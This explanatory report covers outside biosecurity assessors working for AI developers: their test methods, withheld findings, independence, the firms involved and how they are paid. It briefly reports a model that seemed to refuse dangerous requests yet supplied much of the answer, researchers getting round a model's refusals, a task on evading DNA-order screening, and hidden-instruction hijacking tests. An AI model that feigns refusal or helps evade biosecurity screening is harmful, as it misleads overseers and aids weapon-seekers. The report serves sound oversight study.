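# Biosecurity Assessors Hired by AI Developers: Payment, Nondisclosure Terms, and Whether They Can Verify What the Public Cannot See

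## What are outside biosecurity assessors hired to do, and why is so much of it withheld?

Biosecurity assessors are outside firms, nonprofits and laboratories that AI developers hire to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Developers also run such tests themselves, but they bring in outsiders partly for expertise, since few machine-learning engineers have cultured a virus, and partly because a company has a stake in how its own product scores. The worry is that much biological knowledge is dual-use. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, a paper by the assessor SecureBio, gives vaccines as an example. The methods for making them can also help someone engineer and produce a dangerous virus. An AI model that helps a graduate student troubleshoot a failed experiment might do the same for someone who intends harm.

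### What the testing involves

Assessors would like to measure uplift, the ability a person gains from using the model beyond what the same person would have with other resources, such as the internet. The direct method is to give one group the model and another a search engine, set both the same task, and compare the results. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes these studies as the baseline for interpreting simpler tests. The studies are slow, however, and the institute does not think it practical to run one for every worrying ability. The tasks also have to be harmless stand-ins, because nobody can ask volunteers to attempt the dangerous ones.

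Most testing therefore relies on question sets. *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, by Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, describes how evaluators put hundreds of questions to the model and score the answers automatically. The best-known set is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio describes as 322 questions on practical laboratory work, such as isolating viruses, growing tissue and working out why an experiment failed. Its writers left out overtly hazardous material. A harmless invented question of this kind might describe a student who uses PCR, the standard method for copying a stretch of DNA, and gets no product from her sample, although a control sample in the same run worked. It would ask what she should suspect first. Someone with bench experience would suspect the sample, because the control worked with the same reagents and machine.

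Test questions that come closer to dangerous information are published with details withheld. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, includes a made-up example with the pathogen's name and the trait in question blacked out, and a note that four missing steps of the model's answer ran to about 600 words. A reader can judge how demanding the question is without learning how to do what it describes.

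Even when nothing is withheld, a high score on such a set is only indirect evidence. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the virology test as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge and expressly not of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. UK AISI likewise warns against making strong claims based on automated tests alone.

Red teaming is less mechanical. Experts act as an attacker would to find harmful abilities or weak safeguards. Organisations define the term differently. UK AISI uses it for both the search for harmful abilities and the search for weak safeguards, whereas OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, uses it only for stress-testing safeguards and has another name for work in which experts explore what a model can do.

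The most common safeguard is training a model to refuse hazardous requests, and many developers add separate filters that block them. A good safeguard has to distinguish between requests and, in some cases, between users. SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark sorts 542 expert-written prompts into those a model should refuse to answer for everyone, those it should answer only for verified researchers, and those it should always answer.

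Refusals make it hard to measure what a model can do, so assessors ask for a railfree (or helpful-only) model, a version without the developer's safeguards or trained refusals. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives an example from OpenAI's flagship model in the summer of 2026. One task concerned getting past the screening that DNA-synthesis companies apply to orders. The safeguarded version refused the task outright, while the railfree version scored higher on it than any model SecureBio had tested before. An assessor with access only to the safeguarded version would have learned nothing about the model's ability on this task.

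The public usually learns about this work from a system card, the developer's own report on a model's tests and safeguards. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, OpenAI says it is treating the new models as "High" capability in biological and chemical risk, a grade from its internal safety policy, and describes the safeguards it built in response. The developer writes the card and chooses its contents, including what to repeat from outside assessors. McCaslin and colleagues complain that developers often leave basic details of method out of these documents.

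### Checking a claim, or adding labour

Developers hire assessors for different jobs, and the differences matter to anyone relying on the results. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists three. The first is independent evaluation, in which an outside team tests a model with its own methods and makes its own claim about some ability.

In a methodology review, by contrast, outsiders study the developer's methods and results and recommend changes, without repeating the tests. OpenAI used this kind of review for gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) it planned to publish. Its staff had retrained the model to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it, and the company reasoned that few outsiders had the infrastructure to repeat the exercise. OpenAI changed the final procedure in response to the reviewers'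 comments, recorded which recommendations it adopted, and gave reasons for rejecting the others.

The remaining form is expert probing, where specialists use the model themselves and fill in structured surveys. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, a panel of experts tested a helpful-only model on biological scenarios they devised and scored how much it could help an expert like themselves compared with a novice.

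The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which the large developers belong, describes three purposes for outside assessments in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). Confirmation means examining how the developer ran its own tests and whether the results support its conclusions. Robustness means testing the same safety claims with other methods the assessor chooses, or attacking the safeguards. Supplementation means providing the developer with expertise or extra staff, for instance by designing a specialised test for the company's internal use. The Forum notes that supplementation is less about evaluating claims about a model's safety.

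*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, makes a distinction that helps to sort these jobs. "Verification" means confirming whether a specific claim is true, and "evaluation" means measuring or analysing the properties of a system. Confirmation is verification in this sense, and a methodology review is one way of doing it. Independent evaluation, which is mostly what the Forum means by robustness, measures the model afresh. Its result may support or undercut the developer's claims, but the assessor does not need to see the developer's evidence. In supplementation, the assessor is in effect temporary staff and does not check anything.

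Expert probing is hard to classify as either a check on the developer or extra labour for it. OpenAI says its expert panel stress-tested its claims about uplift to novices, but OpenAI put the panel's scores into its own overall assessment and drew the conclusion itself, so the panel's work seems closer to extra labour.

Even a genuine check covers only part of a claim. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that replicating a test may require a nearly identical model and complete documentation, which assessors often cannot get. Assessors who review only the methods will not catch mistakes that arise while the test is running, and those who review the whole safety argument rely on documents about how safeguards should work, which may differ from how they do work. So when a system card mentions that outside experts assessed the model, readers need to know what kind of assessment they did.

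### Three reasons for keeping a finding back

A withheld finding is a test result that someone holds and the public cannot inspect. Assessors and developers withhold findings for three main reasons, and a different party decides in each case.

Assessors may withhold material because it is an information hazard, meaning a true statement that could help someone cause harm if published. Testing for biological misuse produces such statements more or less by design. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), advises evaluators to withhold techniques for defeating safeguards and question sets that contain weapons-related answers. It suggests that they publish an account of how they built and validated the question set, perhaps with synthetic examples, and share the details only with governments and others who have a legitimate need. Someone who knows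 the biology is the natural judge of what is too hazardous to publish. Under its published principles, SecureBio makes that decision for its own reports, using BioTIER's list of topics that models should refuse, consultation with people in academia, civil society and government, or both.

Or the material may be a trade secret, such as how the developer trained the model or how its filters work. Only the developer can say with authority what it regards as secret, so it decides, or at least makes the first claim. SecureBio sends companies its reports before publication so that they can identify confidential business information for redaction. It says they have no authority to remove results to hide unfavourable findings, but an outsider will find it hard to dispute a company's claim that a detail is commercially sensitive.

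Finally, findings may be withheld because the model is unreleased. Assessors often work in the weeks before a launch, when even the model's existence may be confidential, and whoever sets the launch date also decides when this reason ends. In the contract excerpts OpenAI has published, confidentiality depends on whether the model version is available to the general public when the assessor wants to publish. Railfree variants are normally never released, so this reason can outlast the launch for the most informative tests.

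One result can fall under all three reasons for withholding. Suppose that, a month before launch, a railfree model gives a dangerously specific answer that also reveals a gap in the developer's filters. The biologist wants the answer withheld, the company's lawyers want the gap withheld, and the launch team wants nothing said about the model. A reader who sees a redaction in the report cannot tell which of them asked for it, or whether the finding was merely embarrassing. SecureBio addresses this by stating whether its redactions materially affect its conclusions.

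Assessors also have a more mundane reason for secrecy, which concerns their tests more than their findings. Published questions tend to end up in the training data of later models, and a good score shows little if the model has already seen the questions. SecureBio therefore keeps some questions entirely private and does not give developers the answers to the rest of its private sets.

### What an independent verifier would need

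Suppose a developer announces that its model gives no serious help with biological weapons but withholds the evidence, perhaps for good reasons. It adds that an outside assessor has looked at the matter, and the assessor confirms this. The public still can't tell how thorough the review was or whether the assessor objected. The assessor may have worked through the full record of tests, questioned the staff who ran them, and tried the model without its safeguards for a month. It may have spent only an afternoon with a summary, or objected strongly and been unable to say so.

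A developer may also claim that its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk from a model that could be dangerous. OpenAI says this of GPT-5.6, whose biological capability it treats as High. To check this claim, assessors have to attack the safeguards as well as measure what the model knows.

The public can still get a trustworthy answer when evidence is withheld. Brundage and colleagues point out that other industries handle confidential evidence through auditors, who examine it in private and publish conclusions that outsiders rely on. McCaslin and colleagues propose a modest version for biology: the developer leaves the hazardous details out of its public report, gives them to an independent third party such as a government institute, and publishes that party's statement. Both ideas depend on an independent verifier, meaning one that can examine the evidence, reach its own conclusion and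 report it, whether or not the examined party likes it. This definition gives four tests: access, competence, freedom from control by the tested party, and freedom to report an unwelcome result.

Assessors need access to enough evidence to settle the particular claim they are checking. For measuring a model's abilities, UK AISI's list includes a helpful-only model alongside the one the developer will release, the ability to switch safeguards on and off and to retrain the model, technical discussions with the company's own testers, and adequate time. Verifying the developer's account of its own tests also requires the records of those tests. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels by how much the auditor must take on trust from the company. They judge that the top two levels are not yet feasible for anyone. At the highest, an auditor could rule out material deception.

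Assessors need expertise in both biology and model testing, because a virologist may not know how to draw out a model's full ability and a specialist in model testing may not recognise a dangerous answer. The Frontier Model Forum says that people with both skills remain scarce. When UK AISI wrote its early lessons, it thought the science was too young for any outside evaluator, however skilled, to certify a system as safe.

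Freedom from control depends on who chooses the assessor, the methods and the conclusions. A company can influence all three without asking for a favourable answer, for example by narrowing the scope of the work or hiring someone else next time. Brundage and colleagues want assessors to disclose their financial ties, and want standard terms of engagement so that developers cannot shop for a friendly assessor.

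An assessor may report its conclusions freely in practice even though the developer has the right to block them. The clearest example comes from outside biology. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests how far AI systems can work on their own, examined GPT-5.6 Sol with access to a railfree version and the model's raw reasoning. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's review was informally understood to be for catching confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions because of it. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Such a right matters even if it is never used, because a reader of a favourable report cannot know whether an unfavourable one would have appeared.

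## Which firms do this work, and for which developers?

Few firms do biological testing for AI developers, and the same names recur in the public documents. This work effectively began with Gryphon Scientific, a Maryland consultancy that worked for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in 2023.

### Gryphon Scientific and its sale to Deloitte

Gryphon worked on biosecurity long before it worked on AI. Deloitte, which later bought the business, dates Gryphon's work to 2005. In 2016, according to Pandora Report's *The Gryphon Scientific Biosecurity Collection*, the US National Institutes of Health commissioned the firm to assess the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that can make a dangerous pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease.

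Gryphon Scientific's AI work began in February 2023. That December, Casagrande told a US Senate forum that the firm had since been working with the developers of "leading (and niche)" language models (*Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, 2023). He said this work included red teaming, reusable tests, controlled experiments and writing biosecurity policies. Helping with a policy means advising the developer, so the firm was already doing more than checking.

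Anthropic described its side of this effort in July 2023, in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety*. Its previously published red teaming had relied on crowdworkers, few of whom could tell a correct answer about a pathogen from a plausible but wrong one. Anthropic was now turning to areas that affect national security, and it had just joined White House commitments that included outside security testing. Gryphon, meanwhile, was offering the same skills to the US government. In *IARPA BENGAL Lightning Talk*, a set of slides for an intelligence research agency, Gryphon advertised its experience with language-model threats for both governments and model developers.

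OpenAI also worked with Gryphon, and together they wrote 60 multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people pick up in a laboratory and rarely write down. OpenAI has never published the questions and still uses them, so Gryphon's name appears in the GPT-5.6 system card of July 2026. Choosing the experts' most common answer to each question gives a score of 80%. GPT-5.6 Terra, a cheaper model than Sol, scored 84.1% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct. OpenAI suspects, probably rightly, that the test is saturated, meaning that models now score too high for it to separate them.

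Gryphon had ceased to be a separate business more than two years before that card appeared, though a reader of the card could easily suppose that Gryphon had examined GPT-5.6. On 29 April 2024, the accounting and consulting group Deloitte announced that it had acquired substantially all of Gryphon's assets and that the team would join it (Deloitte, 2024). *Deloitte Buys Gryphon Scientific in Biosecurity and Public Health Capability Expansion Push* (Edwards, 2024) reported that the price was undisclosed and that the two companies planned to build AI applications for public health through a Deloitte unit serving federal health agencies. The former Gryphon team now works inside Deloitte Consulting LLP.

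Deloitte has since done at least two jobs for Anthropic, presumably with that team. One was grading an uplift trial, which Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) summarises. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without access to a version of Claude that had no guardrails. SepalAI and Mercor, which supply AI developers with paid specialists, provided the participants, and Deloitte scored the plans against a detailed rubric.

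The groups were small, and writing a good plan falls short of building a working weapon. Still, as of July 2025 the institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, listed no such trial for Anthropic's competitors Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. Deloitte's other job was to help write two virology tasks with SecureBio and Signature Science.

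### SecureBio, which builds tests and also runs them

SecureBio is a nonprofit research organisation focused on catastrophic biological risk. *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026), a review of 2025 by its executive director and head of AI, reports that SecureBio's AI team tripled in size that year and combines virology, machine learning, software engineering and policy. Besides the Virology Capabilities Test, the team has built private tests on molecular biology and human pathogens, and others in which an AI agent must complete a computational biology task. It licenses tests to several developers, recruits experts to provide human scores for comparison, and assesses models before release.

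Mueller and Donoughe add that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited SecureBio's tests in model cards or risk frameworks. Those citations don't by themselves show that SecureBio examined the models, because a developer can run a published or licensed test itself and report the score. The clearest public evidence that SecureBio has examined unreleased models concerns OpenAI. SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and a railfree one, with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off, and it has published reports under its own name on both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

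The GPT-5.6 card contains results from both arrangements. OpenAI ran 350 of SecureBio's virology questions itself and recorded 55.5% for Sol. SecureBio separately reported 53.5% on its Virology Capabilities Test for its strongest configuration. The similar scores are some reassurance that the tests were run correctly, but they cannot show that the questions measure what matters, because both runs used SecureBio's questions. The human comparison, an average of 22.1% among 36 virologists, also comes from SecureBio.

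Developers decide how to interpret that comparison with experts. OpenAI sets its warning line at 31%, roughly the score of the 80th-percentile expert, while Anthropic uses the experts' average. Both companies' latest models score well above either line, so the difference hardly matters now. In *Frontier Red Team*, Anthropic says that Claude went from below the expert baseline to comfortably above it within a year.

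Developers can also drop a test. Anthropic's September 2026 system card covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, of which Mythos has looser biological safeguards and is for vetted users. In it, the company says it will retire SecureBio's test of a model's ability to evade DNA-order screening because the automatic scoring may reject some valid designs and pass some that would not work biologically. The objection is reasonable, and developers should disclose such doubts, but this means the company being examined chooses which outside tests stay in its public record.

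SecureBio also helps make models safer, which complicates its position as a tester. It gave developers training datasets and lists of dangerous topics for filtering the text that models learn from. Mueller and Donoughe say this material went directly into the design of several leading models, which they do not name. On its page *AI and Biotechnology Risks*, SecureBio describes such work with developers and nonprofits as a regular part of its work. If it later assesses one of those models, it will partly be judging its own contribution, since a low score on a virology test would reflect well on the filter. Nothing in the record suggests this has distorted a result, and an organisation that knows which topics are dangerous is the obvious one to ask for a list. Readers of its reports would still want to know which models were involved.

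Two SecureBio staff members co-wrote the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, which has eight authors. SecureBio also helped write AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for how assessors should work.

### Signature Science and the shared virology tasks

Signature Science, LLC is a scientific consulting firm for government and industry, and a subsidiary of the Southwest Research Institute, a research organisation in Texas. It launched its AI safety services in 2023. Unlike a team of question-writers, it has working laboratories. *AI Safety & Performance Consultation Services* lists human uplift studies at the bench and a service in which the firm's scientists order the materials that a customer's AI tool recommends and follow the tool's protocol to see whether it works.

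The same list includes writing question-and-answer pairs, which the firm says can be used both to evaluate a model and to train it to answer accurately. Correcting a model's mistakes about laboratory chemistry makes it more useful to researchers and, on some topics, to people who intend harm. Signature Science says its staff look for flawed science in the model's answers and also flag answers that could help somebody cause harm.

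It is associated with Anthropic because it developed two virology tasks with SecureBio and Deloitte. *SecureBio*, an unsigned online summary of the evaluations of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, credits the tasks to these three organisations. Anthropic does the same in the Mythos 5.1 card, where it calls the tasks "previously developed" and refers readers to earlier cards for details. The tasks require a model to design every stage of a complex, many-step process for acquiring a pathogen, rather than answer multiple-choice questions. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one and 0.87 on the other, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable.

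Anthropic lists the three makers together, so an outsider cannot tell who wrote the scenarios, who wrote the grading scheme, or whether any of them saw the results for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic says only that it ran most of the model's evaluations in-house.

Signature Science also has a government client, the US government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In October 2025 the firm announced an agreement with CAISI to develop ways of measuring what leading models can do in chemistry and biology (Signature Science, 2025). It is a basic ordering agreement, which sets the terms on which an agency can place orders later. Its $3 million value is a ceiling, so it doesn't show how much work CAISI has ordered. SecureBio also has a research contract with CAISI and takes part in one for the European Union's AI Office. A government client is valuable to a firm that mostly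 serves developers because the government has no model to sell. But the same few specialists may supply both CAISI's questions and a developer's, and the two sets would then tend to miss the same things.

### Frontier Design Group

For Mythos 5.1, Frontier Design Group, LLC ran what Anthropic calls a beneficial red teaming tabletop exercise, in which participants use the model to defend against a biological threat. Five biologists with PhDs each worked with a specialist in using language models, and had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered strain of rice blast, a fungus that attacks crops. Two teams included plant pathologists and three had general microbiologists. The exercise tested whether a generalist with the model could match a specialist. This matters to Anthropic because it would consider a model far more dangerous if it could replace the few experts able to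 develop a new weapon.

The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Frontier Design Group concluded that generalists largely overcome the expertise gap in this scenario, and Anthropic says it agrees. But five teams are too few to settle the matter, and because every team had the model, only the participants' impressions support the claim that they could not have managed without it.

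The firm has also published work outside any developer's card. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes a project the firm shared with another company, Nemesys Insights, which employs nine of the ten authors. The researchers gave a freely available model 1,010 open-ended prompts about bacterial weapons, using known methods to get around its refusals, and asked 15 experts to rate the answers. Some were microbiologists. Others knew about biological weapons or about how terrorists and states run covert operations, since obtaining and using a weapon involves much besides biology.

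The team chose the model, in part to save money, and withheld its name. The model refused only about 8% of the prompts, and the team thought that identifying such a compliant model could help an attacker. No developer had a say in either decision, but the public still cannot connect the finding to a product.

### Dyno Therapeutics, and experts without a firm

Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company that designs harmless viruses to carry gene therapies, supplies both Anthropic and OpenAI. It has unpublished experimental data, which no model can have seen in training. One of its tests for Anthropic asks a model to design RNA sequences that score highly on an undisclosed laboratory measurement. Dyno has given the same challenge to 57 people since 2018, and the card calls them "human candidates", which suggests that the challenge began as a recruitment exercise. Anthropic sent the model's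 answers to Dyno, which graded them with the rubric it uses for people.

Both developers also use a Dyno test of how well a model predicts which altered versions of a virus's outer shell will still assemble properly. Dyno supplied the data for this test, and each developer set its own warning threshold. Anthropic's threshold is met if the model beats ESM-2, a freely available program for analysing proteins, by reasoning alone, and Mythos 5.1 did. OpenAI gives its models 5,000 worked examples to learn from, scores them on a different scale, and sets its threshold at 0.600. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.529, below the threshold but above ESM-2's 0.288 on that scale. The two set-ups differ too much to rank the models against each other, but a developer whose threshold is ESM-2's score will see a warning sign sooner than one whose threshold is about twice that score.

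Much of the outside testing involves no firm. Anthropic's red teaming of Mythos 5.1 relied on a panel of specialists in virology, biosecurity, and chemical and biological defence, whose names and employers are not in the card. The biologists gave the model a median of 2 on a scale of 0 to 4 for uplift, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. Two of the three chemists considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0. Anthropic gives these judgements a lot of weight because it regards its automated tests as necessary but not sufficient. OpenAI used a survey of 20 independent experts, also unnamed, to help set the warning thresholds for two of its design tests.

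### Who tested which model

The outside testers named in a system card may not work on biology. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI names the security firm Irregular and UK AISI for cybersecurity work, and the only outside assessment in the section on biological capability is SecureBio's. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the company Gray Swan tested whether hidden instructions in a document or web page could hijack the model. The table below includes only biological work, so a developer missing from it may still have hired outside testers.

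| Developer | Model | Outside body | Task | Who published the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude models of 2023 | Gryphon Scientific | Early biological testing | Gryphon, in general terms, in Casagrande's statement |
| Anthropic | Claude without safeguards, by mid-2025 | Deloitte | Grading plans in an uplift trial | Anthropic, in its card, as summarised by the Future of Life Institute |
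| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 | SecureBio, Deloitte, Signature Science | Developing two long virology tasks | Anthropic, in its card |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 | SecureBio, with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety | Supplying the Virology Capabilities Test | Anthropic published the score; SecureBio published a paper on the test |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Frontier Design Group | Tabletop exercise on crop defence | Anthropic, in its card |
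| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Dyno Therapeutics | Two sequence tests | Anthropic, in its card |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | Pre-release assessment | SecureBio, under its own name |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | SecureBio | Pre-release assessment | SecureBio, under its own name, and OpenAI, in its card |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 family | Gryphon Scientific (now part of Deloitte) | Co-writing 60 questions, before the sale | OpenAI, in its card |
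| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 family | Dyno Therapeutics | Virus-shell test | OpenAI, in its card |

SecureBio publishes its own reports on named commercial models. The public learns of most other assessors' involvement only from the developer's model card.

At least six outside organisations contributed to the biology section of the Mythos 5.1 card. Even so, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, posted on the forum LessWrong, criticises Anthropic for disclosing no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological risk. It notes that Anthropic gave third parties a near-final version to examine for other dangers, such as the model acting on its own. The reviewers agree with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 probably cannot replace the rare experts needed for a new weapon, but they object that outsiders have to take this on trust and that the human testing behind this conclusion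 may have involved fewer than ten experts.

The complaint seems mostly right. SecureBio, Deloitte, Signature Science and Dyno supplied tests, and Anthropic set the thresholds and combined the results into a verdict. Frontier Design Group came closest to an independent assessment because it drew its own conclusion about what the model could do for people, but that conclusion concerned a single farming scenario and reached the public through Anthropic.

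The reviewers want a third party to see all the non-public data behind such a verdict, ask the company follow-up questions, and publish its own conclusions. They cite SecureBio's report on one of Anthropic's Risk Reports as an example to follow. Risk Reports periodically assess all of Anthropic's models together, but the company publishes them on a separate schedule from its model releases. The latest, from August 2026, covers models as of 15 July, so it leaves out Mythos 5.1.

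## Who pays the assessors, and how?

SecureBio, whose reporting those reviewers praise, has several sources of income. Developers pay it for assessments and license its tests, governments and philanthropists fund its research, and in 2026 a foundation that owns part of OpenAI gave it a large grant.

### Fees, credits and covered costs

OpenAI says it offers all of its outside assessors direct payment, a subsidy for using its models, or both. The subsidy may come as API credits, which are allowances for running a model from one's own software. Some assessors decline compensation because of their views about taking a developer's money. OpenAI says payment never depends on the results.

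This commitment matters, but it rules out only a bonus for a favourable result. An assessor hoping for another contract still has an incentive to give the developer one. OpenAI's statement also gives no payment amounts. One of the contract clauses published with it makes the agreement's terms confidential, so an assessor bound by that clause may need OpenAI's permission to reveal what it earned.

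Assessors differ in how much they ask for. SecureBio requests enough to cover its costs on some engagements with for-profit firms and accepts no payment on others. A developer that covers only costs is still paying salaries, since the main cost of this work is presumably staff.

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) describes a more commercial approach. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour and does not specialise in biology, generally asks to be paid fair market value. It argues that evaluators deserve fair pay, as in larger and older industries, at least until the field develops better ways of funding them.

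SecureBio also earns money from developers between assessments, for example by checking the quality of evaluations. Mueller and Donoughe describe licensing its tests as a more durable model than one-off work. Licence income doesn't depend on the wording of any one report, but the developer still decides whether to keep using a test. Anthropic retired the DNA-screening test when it no longer trusted it.

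METR takes no payment for its risk assessments and says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. It does use "significant free tokens" from them. Tokens are the small units of text by which developers meter and price the use of a model. Testing a developer's own model requires tokens, but METR also uses free tokens for its research and engineering, where they replace something it would otherwise have to buy. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, has listed this free access among the organisation's conflicting incentives and noted that several companies provide it even when METR is not running a particular evaluation for them.

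### Grants, donations and government contracts

Developers' money can also reach assessors through intermediaries. SecureBio's AI team received several grants in 2025 from the Frontier Model Forum (which Mueller and Donoughe call the "Foundation Model Forum"), partly for research on AI agents and on operational security. The Forum's members are the companies whose models SecureBio assesses. A pooled fund gives each company less control than a direct contract would, but a finding that reflected badly on the whole industry would still embarrass the Forum.

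Some of the money comes from developers' staff. SecureBio receives funding from Anthropic employees and also evaluates Anthropic's work. These donors may give because they worry about the technology, but many people at AI companies own shares in their employer, so they also gain when its products appear safe.

METR does not accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction, according to its *Why donate?*. The phrase "at their direction" presumably covers gifts that an employee routes through a fund. METR's position used to be looser. Barnes was open to donations from individual employees, provided that senior decision-makers were excluded and the total stayed below half of METR's funding.

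Philanthropic grants let an assessor plan beyond the next contract. SecureBio's AI team has a multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving, a large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Under its old name, the funder recommended $1,420,937 over three years for SecureBio's research on the risks of advanced biotechnology, and $570,000 for a project on early warning of outbreaks led by Jeff Kaufman, who now runs SecureBio's Detection division. A $37,000 grant from March 2025, *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements*, supported a study of how experts perform on the Virology Capabilities Test. Developers base their warning thresholds on human comparisons of this kind, so small philanthropic grants can influence those thresholds.

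METR relies mainly on donations. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED.

Governments also pay assessors. SecureBio has contracts with CAISI and for the EU's AI Office. METR earns a small part of its income advising the same EU office and lists UK AISI as a funder. Government funding makes assessors less dependent on developers for money, but they still need a developer's consent to access an unreleased model.

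Assessors who refuse all money connected to AI companies may have to delay or shrink their work, as Kaufman's estimate for his own division, Detection, suggests. He thinks turning down money linked to OpenAI would have delayed the work by about six months. If he had also refused money linked to other AI firms, mainly from Anthropic employees, and money from Coefficient Giving, which he thinks probably belongs in the same category, fundraising would have been extremely hard. He expects Detection would have had to shrink drastically or do less valuable work to please other funders.

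### The OpenAI Foundation's grant

The most disputed payment went to SecureBio's Detection division, which does not assess AI models. The OpenAI Foundation gave it $17.2 million, more than eight times the total of the three Open Philanthropy grants above. Detection sequences all the genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs to spot engineered pathogens that are not on any list of known threats. Over the next year, SecureBio plans to use the money to cut the time from sample to result from fourteen days to three, sequence more material, and collect nasal swabs in three more cities.

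The foundation is a nonprofit whose endowment is a stake of about a quarter in OpenAI's for-profit company, and the two have almost identical boards. The talks that led to the grant began with the company in May 2025, when Kaufman met Yo Shavit, who was working on national security policy at OpenAI. When Kaufman shared his notes, his team's main response was that OpenAI might start by not making models that could help attackers cause pandemics. Shavit introduced Kaufman to Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, and Shavit and Zaremba both moved to the foundation before it made the grant.

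Zaremba now heads the OpenAI Foundation's AI Resilience programme, whose stated aims include better detection of biological threats. The foundation also says it plans to support independent testing and evaluation of AI models. It could therefore fund assessors directly while most of its wealth depends on the value of a company they assess.

SecureBio keeps this grant in a separate account and can spend it only on Detection, as the foundation required. The AI team has its own leadership and budget, and Detection staff do not review its assessments before publication. SecureBio says the grant places no limits on what any part of the organisation can research, publish or say. According to Kaufman, the foundation made clear that it did not want to influence the AI team, and it asked to review SecureBio's policies to make sure they were strong enough. The AI team encouraged him to take the money.

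The two divisions still work together. Mueller and Donoughe describe how the AI team helped the Nucleic Acid Observatory, SecureBio's detection project, build a tool that sorts suspicious sequences for expert review. They hope for more such projects. The collaboration is sensible science, but it gives the AI team an interest in its colleagues' success that separate accounts cannot remove.

Kaufman's best evidence that the barriers hold comes from April 2026, when the AI team was assessing GPT-5.5. After months of encouraging signals, the foundation had not yet decided on the grant, and the AI team's leaders knew this. The team still published a report that raised a range of concerns. Kaufman considered the most serious to be that the model sometimes appeared to refuse a dangerous request and then supplied much of the answer anyway.

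This is real evidence, because the timing gave SecureBio an obvious reason to hold back, but it is stronger evidence about open suppression than about softened wording. The report's opening summary called the model's refusals in conversation "relatively robust" and left the finding about hidden answers to the body. That may have been an ordinary choice of emphasis, and the summary did warn that refusals could be weakened. Outsiders cannot tell whether the same team would have put the finding first if no grant had been pending.

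Kaufman does not expect anyone to ask the AI team for a kinder report, but he worries that its staff could gradually become more generous without being asked. He has the same concern about donations from Anthropic employees. He has promised to object publicly, and to resign if necessary, if anyone uses Detection's funding to pressure the AI team. He has also asked readers to speak up if SecureBio's reports seem unfairly kind to OpenAI or Anthropic, or unfairly harsh to compensate.

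He also points out that the two organisations have a closer financial tie than the grant. OpenAI's for-profit company covered SecureBio's costs for the GPT-5.5 assessment, and that money went to the team judging the model. His comparison seems right, but the grant's size and length also matter. Because it lasts only a year, Detection may soon want to apply again, and Kaufman has asked whether this could make the AI team more cautious.

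One critic publicly told Kaufman that payment from developers for evaluations is harmful and that mentioning the problem does not fix it. The critic thought a multi-year grant would have been a better gesture of independence. Kaufman replied that SecureBio had asked for only one year, and conceded that this might have been a strategic mistake.

The critic also complained that the grant gives OpenAI licence to keep making its models better at biology. Kaufman doubts that the grant will change the company's behaviour much, because he thinks commercial pressure already outweighs caution there. His largest concern about the grant is that OpenAI could point to it as proof that the company is acting responsibly.

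### What the funding rules allow

The assessors that have published their funding rules draw the line in quite different places.

| | SecureBio | METR | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for assessments | Costs covered on some engagements, nothing accepted on others | None | Generally fair market value |
| Payment that depends on results | Refused | Does not arise | Refused |
| Other money from developers | Allowed if it gives them no control over the work | None accepted, apart from free tokens | No grants or investments from organisations it assesses or expects to assess |
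| Disclosure or recusal | Funding, or its absence, in every public report | Unresolved conflicts in its reports on companies | Staff with a financial interest sit out the assessment |

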